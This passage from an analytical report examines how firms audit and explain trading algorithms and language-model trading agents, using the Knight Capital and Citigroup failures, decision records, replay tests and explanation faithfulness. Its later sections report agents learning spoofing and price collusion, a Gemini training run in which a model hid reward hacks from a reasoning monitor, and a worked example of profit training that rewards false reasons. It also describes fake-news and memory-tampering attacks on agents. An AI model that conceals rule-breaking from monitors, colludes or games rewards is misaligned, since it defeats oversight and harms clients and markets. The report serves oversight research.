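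A hard block on total positions would have stopped Knight's trading almost at once, because unwanted positions grew by an average of $2.5 million per second. Knight did have a $2 million limit on the account where the unexplained positions accumulated, but had not connected it to anything that could stop orders, and the firm ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. It relied instead on people watching a screen that did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The SEC also criticised Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it.

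The best argument for an explanation at Knight is that an accurate diagnosis would have kept its technicians from making the problem worse. While the router was still trading, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. But Knight could also have disconnected the router first and looked for the cause afterwards. A kill switch gives people time to find an explanation if someone is willing to use it, and Knight had given its technicians no clear guidance on when to disconnect the router.

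### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London made an input error, and an algorithm then carried out the orders. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million to hedge part of a client trade, but typed 58 million into the field for units of a share index instead of the field for dollars. A unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion.

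The trader checked the value in only one field on the screen. A data feed was down, so the software used a price of -1 and displayed -58,000,000, which looked like the intended sale. A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode all the soft blocks without reading the whole list. One of these blocks applied to baskets above $100 million, but its message could not give the basket's value because of the missing data.

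The hard blocks rejected orders for any single stock above $2 billion or 200 million shares, which removed $248 billion from the basket. A final confirmation box showed the remaining $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". Later controls blocked or suspended most of the rest, but Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares by the time the trader cancelled the order, 14 minutes after the pop-up appeared. It lost $48 million, and the FCA (2024) and the PRA fined it a total of £61.6 million.

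The FCA concluded that a hard block on the value of the whole basket would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and its London desk added a $4 billion one 11 days after the error. Such controls also need regular review. Another Citigroup control suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved by a certain percentage. The firm had raised that threshold from 5% to 15% at the start of the pandemic and had not reviewed it since. At 5%, the control would have suspended more of the orders.

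A written reason for the trade would not have stopped it by itself, because the trader had a sensible reason and believed that the order matched it. But if the trader had entered "hedge $58 million" in a separate field and software had compared that with the basket, the comparison would have shown that the order was more than 7,600 times too large. The same check would catch errors that are too small for the hard blocks. An extra zero in the correct field would have produced a basket of $580 million. This is far below the new $4 billion limit, and at an average of less than $2 million per stock, it would probably pass the other hard blocks too. That would leave only a soft block, which the trader could override.

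Human supervision, on which FMSB's argument depends, did badly here. The team that normally monitored such orders was on leave, and its replacement did not escalate 284 alerts about large orders. The PRA found that a second team's system filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team sent its warning 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

The trader noticed the error on a screen of the desk's positions, which showed a negative exposure of $800 million, growing quickly, instead of a positive one of about $1.1 billion. Monitoring outputs worked in the end because the trader, unlike the teams that received the alerts, knew roughly what the exposure should be. For software to do the same, the firm has to give it an independent estimate of the right position, which requires knowing what the trade is supposed to achieve.

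### Wrong orders that look normal

Both failures involved wildly wrong quantities, which limits are good at catching. Limits are much less useful when the quantity is ordinary but the reason is wrong, as with the 950 shares or the DX Terminal Pro sales justified by invented rules.

FMSB describes a harder case, in which two dealers use reinforcement-learning agents to quote prices for corporate bonds. One agent might learn to get better trades by placing large orders on the opposite side of the market and quickly cancelling them. This is spoofing, a form of manipulation, even if nobody designed the agent to do it. Each order could be within the size limit, and orders that never trade do not add to the firm's position. FMSB concludes that, besides limits, the firm needs independent controls that check for prohibited patterns of behaviour.

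Looking for patterns is still a way of watching outputs, and it is probably the best first defence against spoofing. But a pattern takes many orders to emerge, and market makers also cancel orders for honest reasons, such as a change in price. After an alert, the firm has to find out why the orders were cancelled, and evidence from inside the model would help. If an agent's estimate of its future reward rises when it places a large order that it is about to cancel, the firm has good reason to suspect that the agent has learned to mislead other traders.

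An agent can also mistake the effect of its own trades for news about the market. In another FMSB scenario, an agent's purchase raises the price, and the agent responds by buying more, which raises the price further. Each purchase looks like a sensible response to a rising price. A firm could catch this without examining the agent's reasons by comparing price moves with its own share of the trading, but it would have to suspect the problem before building that check.

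Accurate outputs may not be enough in FMSB's third case study, where a pricing system reads notes about a client and recommends a worse price. The firm can look for bias by comparing the prices similar clients receive. But FMSB acknowledges that the firm may have no answer if the client asks why its own price changed.

An earlier, smaller failure at Knight shows what limits can miss. In October 2011, Knight ran a disaster recovery test over a weekend, and on Monday morning one of its desks was still using the test data to generate live quotes. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. A tight price collar might have blocked the worst quotes, but a quote can be close to the market price and still be based on the wrong data. The SEC found that Knight had no way to test whether its systems were using stale data. If the system had stored the source and date of the data behind each quote, a simple program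 could have spotted the test data before the first trade.

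## The case for records that let others reconstruct a decision

A firm that stores the source and date of its data can also keep everything an outsider would need to work out why its system made a particular trade. The argument for doing so is that an agent's explanation is a claim that has to be tested against evidence the agent cannot alter. Ren and colleagues make this argument most fully in their November 2026 survey of research on trading agents.

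They rank evidence as an auditor would. An auditor who wants to know how much cash a company has will trust a letter from its bank more than one from its managers. For trading agents, the ranking runs from weakest to strongest:

1. The agent's own reasoning and stated confidence
2. Internal records, such as logs of orders, tool calls and changes to the agent's memory
3. Stress tests and re-performance, which means making the decision again under the same conditions
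4. Inspection of the model's internals
5. Confirmation from outside, such as an exchange's or broker's records

The ranking orders evidence by how much it can be trusted, so even the top-ranked evidence can fail to explain a decision. For example, a broker's statement can establish how many shares the firm bought, but not why. The order of the middle levels is also debatable, because rerunning a decision without a piece of news can show more about what caused the decision than a probe that detects the news inside the model.

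The ranking also depends on who could have changed the evidence. If the agent can rewrite a log, Ren and colleagues treat that log as the agent's own account, however detailed it is. They conclude that nobody should approve any stage of the investment process based only on the agent's account.

To reconstruct a decision, a reviewer needs the timestamped inputs, the agent's reasoning, a link from the order to the intention behind it, the model's version and settings, and any human approval or override. None of the studies in the survey records all five. The most any study records is three, as Alpha Arena does with inputs, reasoning and the link to the order.

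This finding is provisional. One person coded the studies, many of them from summaries rather than full papers. The coding was also strict, since a study that only named its model got no credit for recording the version. A survey of published research also can't show what records trading firms keep privately.

### The 950-share order, field by field

Suppose that the fictional firm placed its 950-share order on a Monday, and that a hosted language model had rated the morning's headline. A complete decision record might look like this:

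| Field | What the record holds | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| Source data | A news agency's report that the company has won a large government contract, received at 08:41; share prices up to Friday's close; the latest accounts | The news agency, the exchange and the company, from their own archives |
| Inputs | Momentum -1, news +2, value -0.5 | Anyone who recalculates momentum and value; for news, only the firm's log |
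| Holding before the order | 0 shares | The bank that holds the firm's shares |
| Formula | Version 12, with weights of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.3 | The team that controls software releases |
| Headline-rating model | Name, version, prompt and settings | The vendor for the version, the release team for the rest |
| Calculation | Score 0.95; contributions of +1,600, -500 and -150 shares against a baseline of zero | Anyone who has the inputs and the formula |
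| Stated reason | "Momentum and value support the purchase" | Only the language model that wrote it |
| Intent and authorisation | Buy 950 shares at up to €20.10; within the mandate and the 5,000-share limit | The risk function, which runs the control software |
| Human involvement | No approval required and no override; the head of the desk is responsible for the system | The risk function |
| Order and fill | Sent at 09:00:05; 950 shares bought at an average of €20.06 | The exchange and the broker |
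| Replay | The formula always gives 950 shares; the language model rates the headline +2 in 19 of 20 runs | Internal audit, which ran the replay |

The stated reason is the only entry that relies entirely on a model's explanation, and the inputs two rows from the top contradict it. A reviewer who had this record would not need to infer from the order that a news score was missing.

Some of the other entries establish less than they seem to. The news agency's archive confirms what it published and when, but not that the contract exists. In an example from Ren and colleagues, someone altered a headline on its way to the agent, so comparing it with the source exposes the problem. In the fictional firm's case, the agency itself published the false story, so its archive matches the firm's record, and someone still has to call the company to check whether the contract exists.

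The entry for human involvement matters even though nobody intervened. If the field were blank, a reviewer could not tell whether the order needed no approval or the approval had gone missing.

An outside source needs to confirm what an agent held before an order, because agents can be wrong about what they own, as some were in *LiveMACE*. In Ren and colleagues' example, the agent believes it has bought 3,000 shares, but the broker's statement shows 2,800. That agent would base the size of its next order on the wrong holding. The survey found no study that injected faults into an agent's books and then checked those books against a broker's records.

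### Following the false headline to other orders

The headline may have influenced more than one order. To find the others, the firm has to store links between its records as well as the records themselves. Ren and colleagues propose typed links, such as "derived from" for a belief that came from a headline and "uses context" for an order that relied on that belief. Each link also has a label showing whether software observed the connection, the agent declared it or someone inferred it later.

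Suppose the fictional firm also has a research agent, which read the same headline on Monday and stored the note "Outlook improving". On Tuesday the agent considered selling shares in one of the company's suppliers, read its note and kept the shares. On Wednesday it read the note again and bought 400 more. On Thursday it bought a government bond without consulting the note. On Friday the news agency retracted the story.

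A reviewer starts from the headline and follows every link forward. One path leads through the news score of +2 to the 950-share order. Another leads through the stored note to Tuesday's decision to hold and Wednesday's purchase. No path leads to the bond, so the reviewer leaves it alone. Searching the stated reasons for the word "contract" would have missed the 950 shares, because the only reasons given for them were momentum and value. Searching only the orders would have missed Tuesday's decision, because it didn't produce an order.

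The reviewer can then correct the position. With a neutral news score, the formula would have sold 650 shares on Monday, so the position is 1,600 shares too large. The reviewer also has to remove the note, or the agent may rely on it again next week.

Reviewing decisions only after a loss would be risky. Ren and colleagues describe a test called TradeTrap, in which tampering with an agent's stored state led to a 61% loss without triggering the usual safeguards, and false memories persisted from one session to the next. In another test, on teams of trading agents, the median loss from a successful attack was zero, so most of the corrupted decisions would never have shown up in a list of bad trades.

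### Making the decision again

In a replay, a reviewer runs the same system on the recorded inputs and checks whether it makes the same decision. The scoring formula will always do so, but a language model may not.

Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, measured how often agents repeat their decisions when given the same case again. Seven models handled 50 invented cases in each of three tasks: judging suspicious transactions, checking changes to a portfolio and dealing with faulty data. In each case, the model called tools and then chose one of three decisions, such as "approve", "reject" or "modify". The March version of the paper reports more than 4,700 runs. Small models, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, were almost perfectly repeatable but only 20 to 42% accurate. Leading models repeated their decisions 50 to 96% of the time, and their accuracy varied. No model combined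 perfect repeatability with high accuracy.

A successful replay is no evidence that a decision was right. A match rate that sounds high may also not satisfy an examiner who replays ten decisions and expects all ten to match. If each has an independent 96% chance of matching, all ten will match about 66% of the time. With a 50% chance each, all ten will match about once in a thousand attempts.

The March figures call for some caution, especially those for accuracy. A later revision drops the portfolio task because its totals and labels were inconsistent, which leaves just under 3,000 runs. Accuracy here means agreement with the labels that came with the invented cases, and no independent expert has judged whether those labels are financially correct.

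Newer models repeat their decisions more often but take different routes to them. Khatchadourian (2026), in *DFAH-Bench*, had GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 handle 100 cases three times each, using the transaction and data tasks. The analysis covers the 570 runs that belong to complete sets of three. For each case, the agreement rate is the share of runs that match the most common result:

| What has to match | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
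|---|---|---|
| Final decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Tools used, in order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools, what the agent entered and what came back | 51.5% | 45.0% |

Even in the first row, decisions varied in more cases than the score suggests, because a case still scores 67% when one of its three runs disagrees. If every disagreement was of this kind, about 15% of GPT-5.6 Terra's cases included a run with a different decision.

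In the case in the last row, Claude Sonnet 5 used the same four tools in the same order in all three runs and always referred the problem to a person. But in one run it searched past repairs with a different term and found nothing, while in the other two it found a record of 50 earlier cases that people had handled the same way. An auditor who compared only the decisions would not know that one of them lacked this support.

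### Why a replay gives a different answer

Suppose the first replay rates the false headline +1 instead of +2. The score falls from 0.95 to 0.15, and the order from 950 shares to 150. The reviewer can't tell from one replay what caused the change.

A different answer may be due to chance. Developers can set a language model's "temperature" to zero, which makes it take the most likely token each time instead of drawing at random, but Khatchadourian found in earlier work that answers could vary even then. A reviewer can check for this by running the original version many times. If it gives +2 in 19 of 20 runs, the reviewer's +1 was probably a rare chance result.

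The vendor may also have updated the model. If the old version gives +2 in 19 of 20 runs and the new one gives +1 in 18 of 20, the update is the likely cause of the difference. The new version's training data may include the fact that the contract never existed, in which case its lower score would not show what information the old version had on Monday. The firm cannot compare the two versions if the vendor has retired the old one or if the firm never recorded which one it used.

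Finally, the inputs may have changed. An agent that looks up the article again on Friday may receive the retraction. A proper replay has to supply the text the agent received on Monday, so the firm must store what each tool returned as well as the request.

Records of the settings can be wrong too. In a reanalysis of older runs, Khatchadourian found that the logs recorded a temperature of zero for two Claude models, although the requests had not included a temperature. Anyone who relied on those logs would have wrongly ruled out one source of randomness.

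### Systems that keep such records

*NextFund* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that runs eight language models as portfolio managers in the American, Chinese and Hong Kong share markets. In each run, specialist agents analyse prices, news and the economy, and a manager agent turns their signals into trades. The software immediately saves each signal and decision, along with its justification and the prompt used to generate it. The record for each share includes the date, action, quantity, price, justification and the specialists' signals. It also includes decisions to hold, with a quantity of zero.

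These records let Li and colleagues find the step at which two models' decisions diverged. In the first quarter of 2026, Kimi-K2.6 lost 2.9% on American shares and Qwen3.5-Flash lost 11.2%. Their specialists' signals agreed in about 93% of the cases compared, but their final actions agreed only 36% of the time. Kimi's manager held in 396 of 448 decisions, while Qwen's held in 152. The difference arose mostly in how the managers acted on similar analysis, which the returns alone could not have shown. But Li and colleagues warn that the written justifications may match the models' computation only loosely.

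A detailed record is of little use if someone can edit it without being noticed. *CLQT* (Qu and Chen, 2026) addresses this in a benchmark for language models that manage portfolios. For each round of decisions, the software stores the market data, news, signals, target holdings, orders, tool calls and model. It also records which of the agent's memories influenced the round. Ren and colleagues found this link in none of the designs they reviewed, though their survey does not cover *CLQT*.

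The software then seals the round with hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and almost any change to the data produces a different code. Each round's hash depends partly on the previous round's hash. If someone changes Monday's news score from +2 to 0, Monday's record no longer matches its hash. If they recalculate that hash, Tuesday's no longer matches, so they would have to recalculate every hash up to the latest record.

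Qu and Chen acknowledge that someone who controls the whole store can change Monday's record and recalculate every later hash, and the new chain will pass the check. A firm could guard against this by sending the latest hash to its auditor every evening, because a rewritten chain would no longer match the auditor's copies. Under a similar requirement, American brokers must already keep their electronic records either in storage that nobody can overwrite or with a trail that can restore the original.

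Hashes also cannot reveal what the software failed to record. In a further experiment, Khatchadourian deleted tool calls from the records of 48 runs. The repeated runs of each case still agreed perfectly, because their records all had the same gap. A check for required tools caught half of the damaged records. Comparing the records with a second log, kept by the software that ran the tools, caught all of them. But both logs came from the same program, so a fault that affected both could have gone unnoticed.

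*Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (Gong, Samawi and Medda, 2026) focuses on who authorised an order. In its design, the agent can only propose an order. Separate software checks the proposal against the mandate, limits and required approvals and, if it passes, issues a short-lived, single-use token valid only for that exact order. A token for 950 shares would not release an order for 9,500. The record names a responsible person and includes the model's reasoning, but that reasoning does not affect the authorisation.

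This design blocked all 36 improper orders in tests, while an agent with the rules in its prompt let 20 through. All eight proper orders passed under both designs. Gong and colleagues used fixed cases without a live language model, so the result shows that the mechanism works as designed but doesn't show how it would perform on a trading desk. The 950-share order would also have received its token.

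### Cost, volume and secrecy

Storage is the weakest objection to keeping such records, at least for slow agents. An agent that decides every two minutes around the clock makes 720 decisions a day. If each record is 100 kilobytes, a year of records takes up about 26 gigabytes. Fast systems need much more storage. Records of that size for each of Knight Capital's 4 million trades would have filled 400 gigabytes in 45 minutes. But Knight's router made those trades to fill 212 customer orders, so a firm could keep one full record per customer order and link the small trades to it.

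Reading the records takes more work. In *DFAH-Bench*, the tools, entries or results varied in about two-thirds of the cases where all three decisions agreed. A reviewer who investigated every difference would spend most of their time on decisions that had not changed, and many of the differences would be harmless, such as two lookups in a different order. Khatchadourian has not measured what such reviews cost or whether they are worth it.

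Ren and colleagues suggest having another language model read the records first. This model would come from a different model family, be unable to change the records, and cite a record for every finding. A person would then sign off on the result. This could make the volume of records manageable, but nobody has tested the full arrangement yet.

Secrecy is a more serious problem, because a record that lets outsiders reconstruct a trade may also let them copy the strategy or see clients' details. Data suppliers may also forbid firms to pass on prices and articles, which is why Li and colleagues publish their record formats and decision traces without the raw market data. A firm can keep the records private and give outsiders only the hashes, which they can use later to check that nobody has changed the records. But nobody can replay a decision from a hash, so the auditor eventually needs access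 to the data.

### What was available and what mattered

A complete record shows which inputs an agent had, but not which ones influenced its decision. This hardly matters for the scoring formula, because its weights show how much each input contributed. But if a language-model agent reads 40 articles before it buys, the record will link the order to all 40 without showing which ones affected the decision.

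AutoRedTrader, a test cited by Ren and colleagues, fed fake financial news to trading agents. About 69% of the fake items reached the agent's decision, but only about 27% changed the trade. A reviewer who followed the links forward from the fake news would have found many orders that would have been the same without it.

The step that went wrong is also hard to find, even with detailed logs. On Who&When, a test based on failed runs by teams of agents outside finance, the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of the runs and the decisive step in only 14.2%.

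A good record makes a better test possible, because a reviewer can remove one item and run the decision again. Suppose an agent buys in 19 of 20 runs with a false headline and in 18 of 20 without it. The headline belongs in the record of that order, but it probably wasn't the reason the agent bought.

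## Whether explanations match what drove the trade

Rerunning a decision without one of its inputs also tests the explanation for it. If an agent attributes a purchase to a headline but still buys when the headline is removed, the explanation is probably not faithful. The case for asking agents for their reasons depends on how often this happens, as does the case for deriving reasons from the model, since computed attributions can also mislead.

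### Testing a reason against the decision

The fictional firm's language model attributed the 950-share purchase to momentum and value. Anyone with the formula can test that by setting each input to its average of 0 in turn:

| Input set to 0 | Resulting order | Cited in the reason? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Buy 950 shares | |
| Momentum | Buy 1,450 shares | Yes |
| Value | Buy 1,100 shares | Yes |
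| News | Sell 650 shares | No |

Removing either cited input makes the order larger, but only removing news reverses it. A test that changed only the cited inputs would not have shown that the stated reason leaves out news.

To check whether a language model's reasoning text omits something that influenced its answer, researchers plant a hint, see whether it changes the answer, and search the text for any mention of it. Yanda Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models disclosed their use of such hints less than 20% of the time, according to *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026). A trading firm could run the same test in a simulation by planting an invented analyst rating.

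Such tests need many runs, because a language model's decisions vary by chance. If an agent buys in 19 of 20 runs with a headline and in 18 of 20 without it, the difference is 5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 8. The headline may therefore have had no effect, or it may have raised the probability of buying by as much as 20 points. With 400 runs of each kind, the standard error falls below 2 points. Replacing the headline with a dull one about the same company is better than deleting it, because an agent may react to an empty news field.

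If the firm already computes attributions, it can compare rankings instead. Suppose it asks the language model to rank the inputs by importance, and the answer is momentum, value, news. The sizes of the attributions rank them news, momentum, value:

| Input | Stated rank | Attribution in shares | Computed rank | Difference, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 1 | -500 | 2 | 1 |
| Value | 2 | -150 | 3 | 1 |
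| News | 3 | +1,600 | 1 | 4 |

Spearman's rank correlation summarises the match as

ρ = 1 - 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² - 1))

where d is the difference between an input's two ranks and n is the number of inputs. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give -1. Here the squared differences add up to 6, so ρ = 1 - 36/24 = -0.5.

A single score of -0.5 is weak evidence because three inputs have only six possible orders, and half of them would score -0.5 or lower. Over 50 unrelated trades, however, random rankings would average 0 with a standard error of 0.1, so an average of -0.5 would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

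The correlation also ignores whether each input favored buying or selling. A reason that ranked the inputs correctly but wrongly counted momentum as an argument for buying would still score a perfect 1. A firm therefore has to compare the signs as well, and the sentence about the 950 shares gets both signs wrong.

### What models report about their own inputs

AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, compared signs in this way for four small open models. They gave each model financial data and asked it to estimate a probability in three tasks: whether a Polish company would go bankrupt, whether a borrower would repay a loan, and whether a finance employee's licence in Hong Kong would lapse.

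For 250 cases per task, they used SHAP to compute how much each input had moved the estimate. They classed an input's effect as positive if higher values tended to come with higher attributions, negative if higher values tended to come with lower ones, and neutral otherwise. They also asked the models whether each input's effect would be positive, negative or neutral. Random answers would match the SHAP classes about a third of the time.

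| Model | Match, answer only | Match, answer with a brief explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 50.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.6% | 47.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.9% | 37.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.0% | 29.4% |

Mistral and Qwen even misstated whether the most influential input raised or lowered their own bankruptcy estimates. AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the models based their answers on the inputs' names, since a word such as "profit" or "liabilities" suggests an answer regardless of how the model uses the number. They propose replacing the names with neutral labels to show how much of the problem comes from the wording.

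There were only 47 inputs in total, so the results for Mistral and Qwen are hard to distinguish from guessing, though Gemma clearly did better. All four models were also poor at the tasks themselves, with average scores between 0.53 and 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Much stronger models may describe their own behaviour more accurately. The questions were also about each input's general effect, so a model could answer them wrongly and still give the right reason for a particular order.

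A firm can't solve the problem by using an explanation from a conventional model instead. AlMarri and colleagues also computed SHAP values for LightGBM, a standard program for tables of data. These agreed with the language models' values on whether an input raised or lowered the output only 55 to 60% of the time. But computing SHAP values for a language model is slow because it took about 440 calls to the model per case. At that rate, a firm that placed 1,000 orders a day would need 440,000 calls to explain them all.

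### Accurate reasoning about harmful prices

Even a faithful explanation may describe conduct that a regulator would want to stop. Lee and Park had language models set prices for competing firms in a simulated market over 300 rounds. Before setting a price, each model received the previous prices and its own total profit, and reasoned step by step. Lee and Park instructed the models to pursue long-run profit and did not mention cooperation.

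With two firms, ordinary competition would lead to a price of about 1.47, while a price of about 1.92 would maximize their joint profit. Lee and Park's collusion score is 0 when the firms earn the competitive profit and 1 when they earn the highest joint profit. It is negative if they undercut each other enough to earn less than the competitive profit.

To measure faithfulness, they used another language model to list the causal claims in the reasoning text, such as a claim that the rival's price affects the firm's own. They then tested statistically which variables helped to predict which others. The faithfulness score, from 0 to 1, reflects how well the claims matched those results. A separate measure compares how often a model wrote cooperatively or competitively with how often it priced above or below its rival, and 0 means a perfect match. Five of the nine models show the range:

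| Model | Collusion | Faithfulness | Mismatch between stated and actual stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | -2.20 | 0.67 | 0.35 |

GPT-5 had the highest faithfulness score, yet it earned more than half of the extra profit available from collusion. In markets with three firms, where coordination is harder, GPT-5 and the two Claude models still earned more than they would have under competition. Across all nine models in the two-firm market, Lee and Park found no significant relationship between faithfulness and collusion, but nine models are too few to rule out a moderate one.

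Lee and Park conclude that monitoring the reasoning text cannot be the only safeguard against collusion. That seems right for a monitor that checks for mismatches between reasons and behaviour, since it would have given GPT-5 a low priority. But as they acknowledge, a monitor that checked for talk of cooperation could have found it in the Claude models' reasoning. A firm therefore needs both kinds of monitor.

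Sonnet's low faithfulness score may partly result from its success at collusion. In a representative run with three firms, it settled on a nearly constant price within 20 rounds. When prices barely change, the statistical tests have almost nothing to detect. If no rival ever cuts its price, an agent's claim that it would respond to a cut can be true without showing up in the prices. Lee and Park suggest presenting agents with hypothetical actions by a competitor, which could settle the question unless an agent recognises the test and adapts its reasoning.

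The simulated firms had identical costs and sold to simulated customers, so the scores are weak evidence of how much real dealers would collude. Still, two agents quoting bond prices to the same clients could keep the gap between their buying and selling prices wide and explain accurately why they did so, so checking the explanations for faithfulness would not help the clients.

### When asking for a reason changes the choice

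Asking for an explanation can change the decision. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) had 20 language models choose between two gambles, with options like a 70% chance of $100. They asked for the choice alone, the choice with a one-sentence explanation, or the choice with a short mathematical justification, and repeated each question ten times. They then compared the choices with those of someone who always takes the option with the higher expected payoff.

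A one-sentence explanation brought most models closer to that standard, but a mathematical one often moved them away again. The effect was largest for conversational models, which had no special training in mathematical reasoning, but one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, did worse with either kind. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and two smaller reasoning models hardly changed their choices, while two other reasoning models changed theirs significantly when they had to do the mathematics.

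The study used only variations on three pairs of gambles, so the direction of the effect may well be different for trades. It also did not separate explanations written before the choice from those written after it. Whichever direction the effect takes, a firm that tests an agent without asking for reasons, then asks for them when the agent goes live, has not tested the system it runs. ESMA would probably count the request as a material change, so the firm would have to test the agent again. Anyone who replays an order later also has to include the original request for reasons.

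A firm could avoid the effect by asking for the reason in a separate message after the order. But then the agent can fit the reason to the order, which asking beforehand was supposed to prevent. Reasoning models reduce this problem because they write reasoning text anyway, which a firm can store without adding a request.

### Training can change the reasons

How developers train a model affects whether its stored reasoning text stays informative. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called readable reasoning a unique opportunity for oversight because a monitor can search it for an intent to misbehave. They warned that this opportunity may be fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

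In October 2026, Google provided an example. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's reasoning text. A shortcut, or reward hack, is a way to score well without doing the task properly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*:

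- Words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning text.
- Features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more frequent.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A supervisor who counted only how often the model mentioned shortcuts would have reported a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. If the 26% is a fair measure of how many more shortcuts the model took, it took about four times as many without mentioning them at the end as at the start (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2). In a comparable run where the grading no longer included the model's thoughts, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often throughout, so the penalty probably caused the change. Google used a small run that was not part of any production model, so the size of the effect could differ elsewhere.

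Leaving the reasoning text ungraded does not fully protect it from the effects of training. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes how rewarding the final answer can also change the reasoning. A model writes its answer after its reasoning, so harmless-looking reasoning can make a harmless-looking answer more likely. If developers reward such answers, they also reinforce the reasoning that led to them. A firm that trained its agent to write compliant summaries for the risk department might therefore change the reasoning text it was counting on to check those summaries.

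Training on profit can give agents an incentive to break rules. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (2026) analyses agents that are rewarded for completing a mission and penalised when an imperfect monitor catches them breaking a rule. If breaking the rule still increases the average reward after penalties, training can favour agents that treat the rule as an obstacle. It can also favour motivated reasoning, even when the reward doesn't depend directly on the reasoning.

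Suppose a firm trains a trading model on profit, and a forbidden trade earns an extra €1,000 on average. The firm deducts €5,000 from the reward whenever its monitor catches one. The monitor reads the reasoning text and catches 30% of forbidden trades if the text names the forbidden input, but only 10% if it gives another reason:

- With the real reason, the expected gain is €1,000 - 0.3 × €5,000 = -€500.
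- With a false reason, it is €1,000 - 0.1 × €5,000 = +€500.

Training would discourage forbidden trades that the model explains honestly and encourage those it explains falsely, although nobody intended to teach the model concealment. A deduction of €20,000 would discourage both kinds of trade, but only while the monitor caught more than 5% of the concealed ones. Further training could reduce the detection rate below 5%.

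Training on profit can distort a model's stated reasons even without a monitor. If a model is more willing to trade on a merger tip after writing "This is probably public by now", and those trades make money, training will reinforce the excuse along with the trade. When the model writes its reason after the order, training on profit provides no useful correction, because the reason doesn't affect the profit. A model could learn to trade well on news and still attribute its purchases to momentum and value.

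No one knows how strong these pressures are in real trading models. The Google figures don't come from trading, and the profit argument is theoretical. Most firms with language-model agents probably rent them, in which case any damage would have happened during the vendor's training, where the firm can't see it. The trend for models in general is unfavourable. In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what it writes in its reasoning. More capable base models can also do more reasoning without writing anything down. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor have weakened in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute.

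### Holding attributions to the same standard

Attributions are calculated, so an incentive to please a grader can't distort them. But anyone who checks a stated reason against an attribution assumes that there is one correct attribution, which isn't true for most complex models.

The usual methods agree on the fictional scoring formula because its terms simply add up. Suppose instead that a system buys 1,000 × (news × volume² + 0.2 × news) shares. Both inputs are 0 on the baseline day and 1 today, so it buys 1,200 shares. Three common calculations then give different results:

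| Method | Shares due to news | Shares due to volume |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 700 | 500 |
| Integrated gradients | 533 | 667 |
| Removing one input at a time | 1,200 | 1,000 |

These numbers are all correct. The Shapley calculation switches each input in one step, while integrated gradients raise both inputs gradually, which gives the squared volume term more weight. If an agent says that news mattered most, its ranking has a correlation of +1 with the Shapley values and -1 with the integrated gradients. An auditor could therefore judge the same explanation perfectly faithful or completely wrong, depending on which method the firm's software uses.

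The baseline can have a similar effect even for the simple formula. With the week of excellent news as the baseline, the attribution to news shrinks to +0.4, and the computed ranking becomes momentum, news, value. The false ranking of momentum, value, news now scores +0.5 instead of -0.5, even though the model and the trade are the same. A firm should therefore choose the method and the baseline before it looks at any results. Otherwise, it could pick a combination that makes its agent's explanations score well.

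Even after everyone has agreed on both, two systems can have the same attributions but respond differently when the news changes. For example, a second version of the scoring system could replace the term 0.8 × news with 3.2 × news - 1.2 × news². At today's news score of +2, both terms equal 1.6, and at the baseline of 0, both equal 0. Shapley values and integrated gradients therefore credit news with 1,600 shares in either system. If the news were slightly weaker, at +1.5, the original system would reduce its purchase from 950 shares to 550, while the second would raise it to 1,450.

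A trader who saw only the attribution could not tell whether weaker news would mean a smaller or a larger order. More computing power wouldn't help, because the attributions are already exact. They divide up the difference between the system's output on the baseline inputs and its output on today's inputs, and many models can produce the same division while responding in opposite ways to small changes in today's inputs. The trader can find out only by running the system with the weaker news.

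Attributions therefore need testing much as written explanations do, by changing the inputs and rerunning the system. AlMarri and colleagues also recommend shuffling the labels or the inputs. If an explanation stays the same after the shuffling, it cannot depend much on what the model learned from the data.

### Flagging trades with unfaithful explanations

An unfaithful explanation does not reliably show why a trade happened, but it can still help a firm find a trade that needs attention. A simple program with no access to the model can detect that the inputs contradict the reason given for the 950-share order, and send the order and the reason to a person.

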